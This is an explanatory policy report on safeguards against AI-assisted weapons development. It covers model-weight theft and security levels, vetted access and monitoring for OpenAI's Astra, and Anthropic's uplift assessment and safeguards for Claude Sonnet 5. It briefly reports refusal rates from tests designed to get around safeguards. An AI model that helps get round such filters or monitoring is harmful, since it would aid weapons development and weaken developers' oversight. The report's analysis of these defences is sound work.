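| Anthropic's own plan | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, outside testing, threat intelligence and security controls | Protections at least as strong for a wider set of uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection and response |

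Theft matters because the developer's filters do not apply to a stolen copy. An opportunistic thief takes whatever is easy to reach, so ordinary precautions such as central control over software updates and outside applications may be enough. But a well-resourced group can target one company for months. SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels for AI models, is meant to withstand most operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations.

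Anthropic commits to less in the second row than it recommends. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. Its plan for new weapons includes no such expectation and doesn't mention SL4. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers might set the pace. This reason concerns competition between companies, and well-resourced thieves remain just as hard to stop.

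Early detection of an attack is most useful when prevention is least reliable. Nobody can be confident of keeping a determined state away from a valuable model, but governments can look for signs of a weapons programme or an unusual outbreak, whichever model the attackers used. CSIS also wants governments to invest in disease surveillance, adaptable vaccines and faster manufacturing. These measures also reduce the harm from novices, but they are especially valuable against a new weapon because no vaccine or treatment will be ready for it.

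### Vetting and limited access

Vetted access lets a developer restrict a dangerous ability without withholding it from the people who need it for defence or research. With Astra, OpenAI gave the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get a more restricted version, and OpenAI applies still tighter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

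OpenAI combined these limits with filters, monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests. In a set of tests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share of requests that got through by almost four fifths, but attackers who keep trying can still benefit from the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI's monitoring of higher-risk users now considers more context, which may reveal a pattern that no single request would show. The same approach suits scale gains, where each request may be routine and only the quantity is suspicious.

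Astra can find unknown flaws without guidance, which makes it useful to both novices and experts. There is therefore a purpose for both the filters that apply to most users and the restrictions that apply to a few. OpenAI expects these safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive work.

Vetting usually depends on a person's identity, employer and stated purpose, so it can miss a malicious insider with excellent credentials. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender would probably have qualified for access to any biological model that a developer reserved for biodefence researchers. Vetting therefore works well against outsiders but much less well against some of the skilled attackers who most worry the expert-first side.

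Rare attackers are also difficult to find without turning away many honest people. Suppose 10,001 people apply for access and one of them intends harm. A check that catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the others would have a 90% chance of stopping the attacker, but would also turn away 100 honest people. That may be justified if the attacker could kill millions, but may not be if the model would have helped the attacker only a little.

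### How Anthropic states the two risks for Claude Sonnet 5

Developers can choose suitable safeguards only if they know which actors a model helps. Anthropic assesses novices and experts separately in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model released on 30 June 2026. It considers the model's uplift "limited" for threat actors who could not otherwise develop the weapons being assessed, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by "threat actors with existing expertise".

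This is clearer than a single verdict on uplift. But the meaning of "such weapons" changes within the document. In the detailed findings, the statement appears under the threshold for new weapons. The summary at the front leaves out that context, so a reader might conclude that Sonnet 5 gives novices little help with any chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't make that claim. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model crosses the threshold for known weapons, and it applies the protections for that threshold as a precaution. These include filters, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against theft.

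The uncertainty about experts has no comparable effect on the safeguards. Speeding up experts' work is a scale gain, which Anthropic's threshold for new weapons does not cover. Sonnet 5 could therefore make capable attackers considerably faster without triggering the stronger protections.

Anthropic also did little to reduce the uncertainty. Because Sonnet 5 was less capable than models it had already assessed, Anthropic ran only automated tests and left out expert red teaming and uplift trials. That saves effort on a model that is unlikely to change the overall risk. But no expert used Sonnet 5 in the tests, so the tests could not measure how much it would speed experts up.
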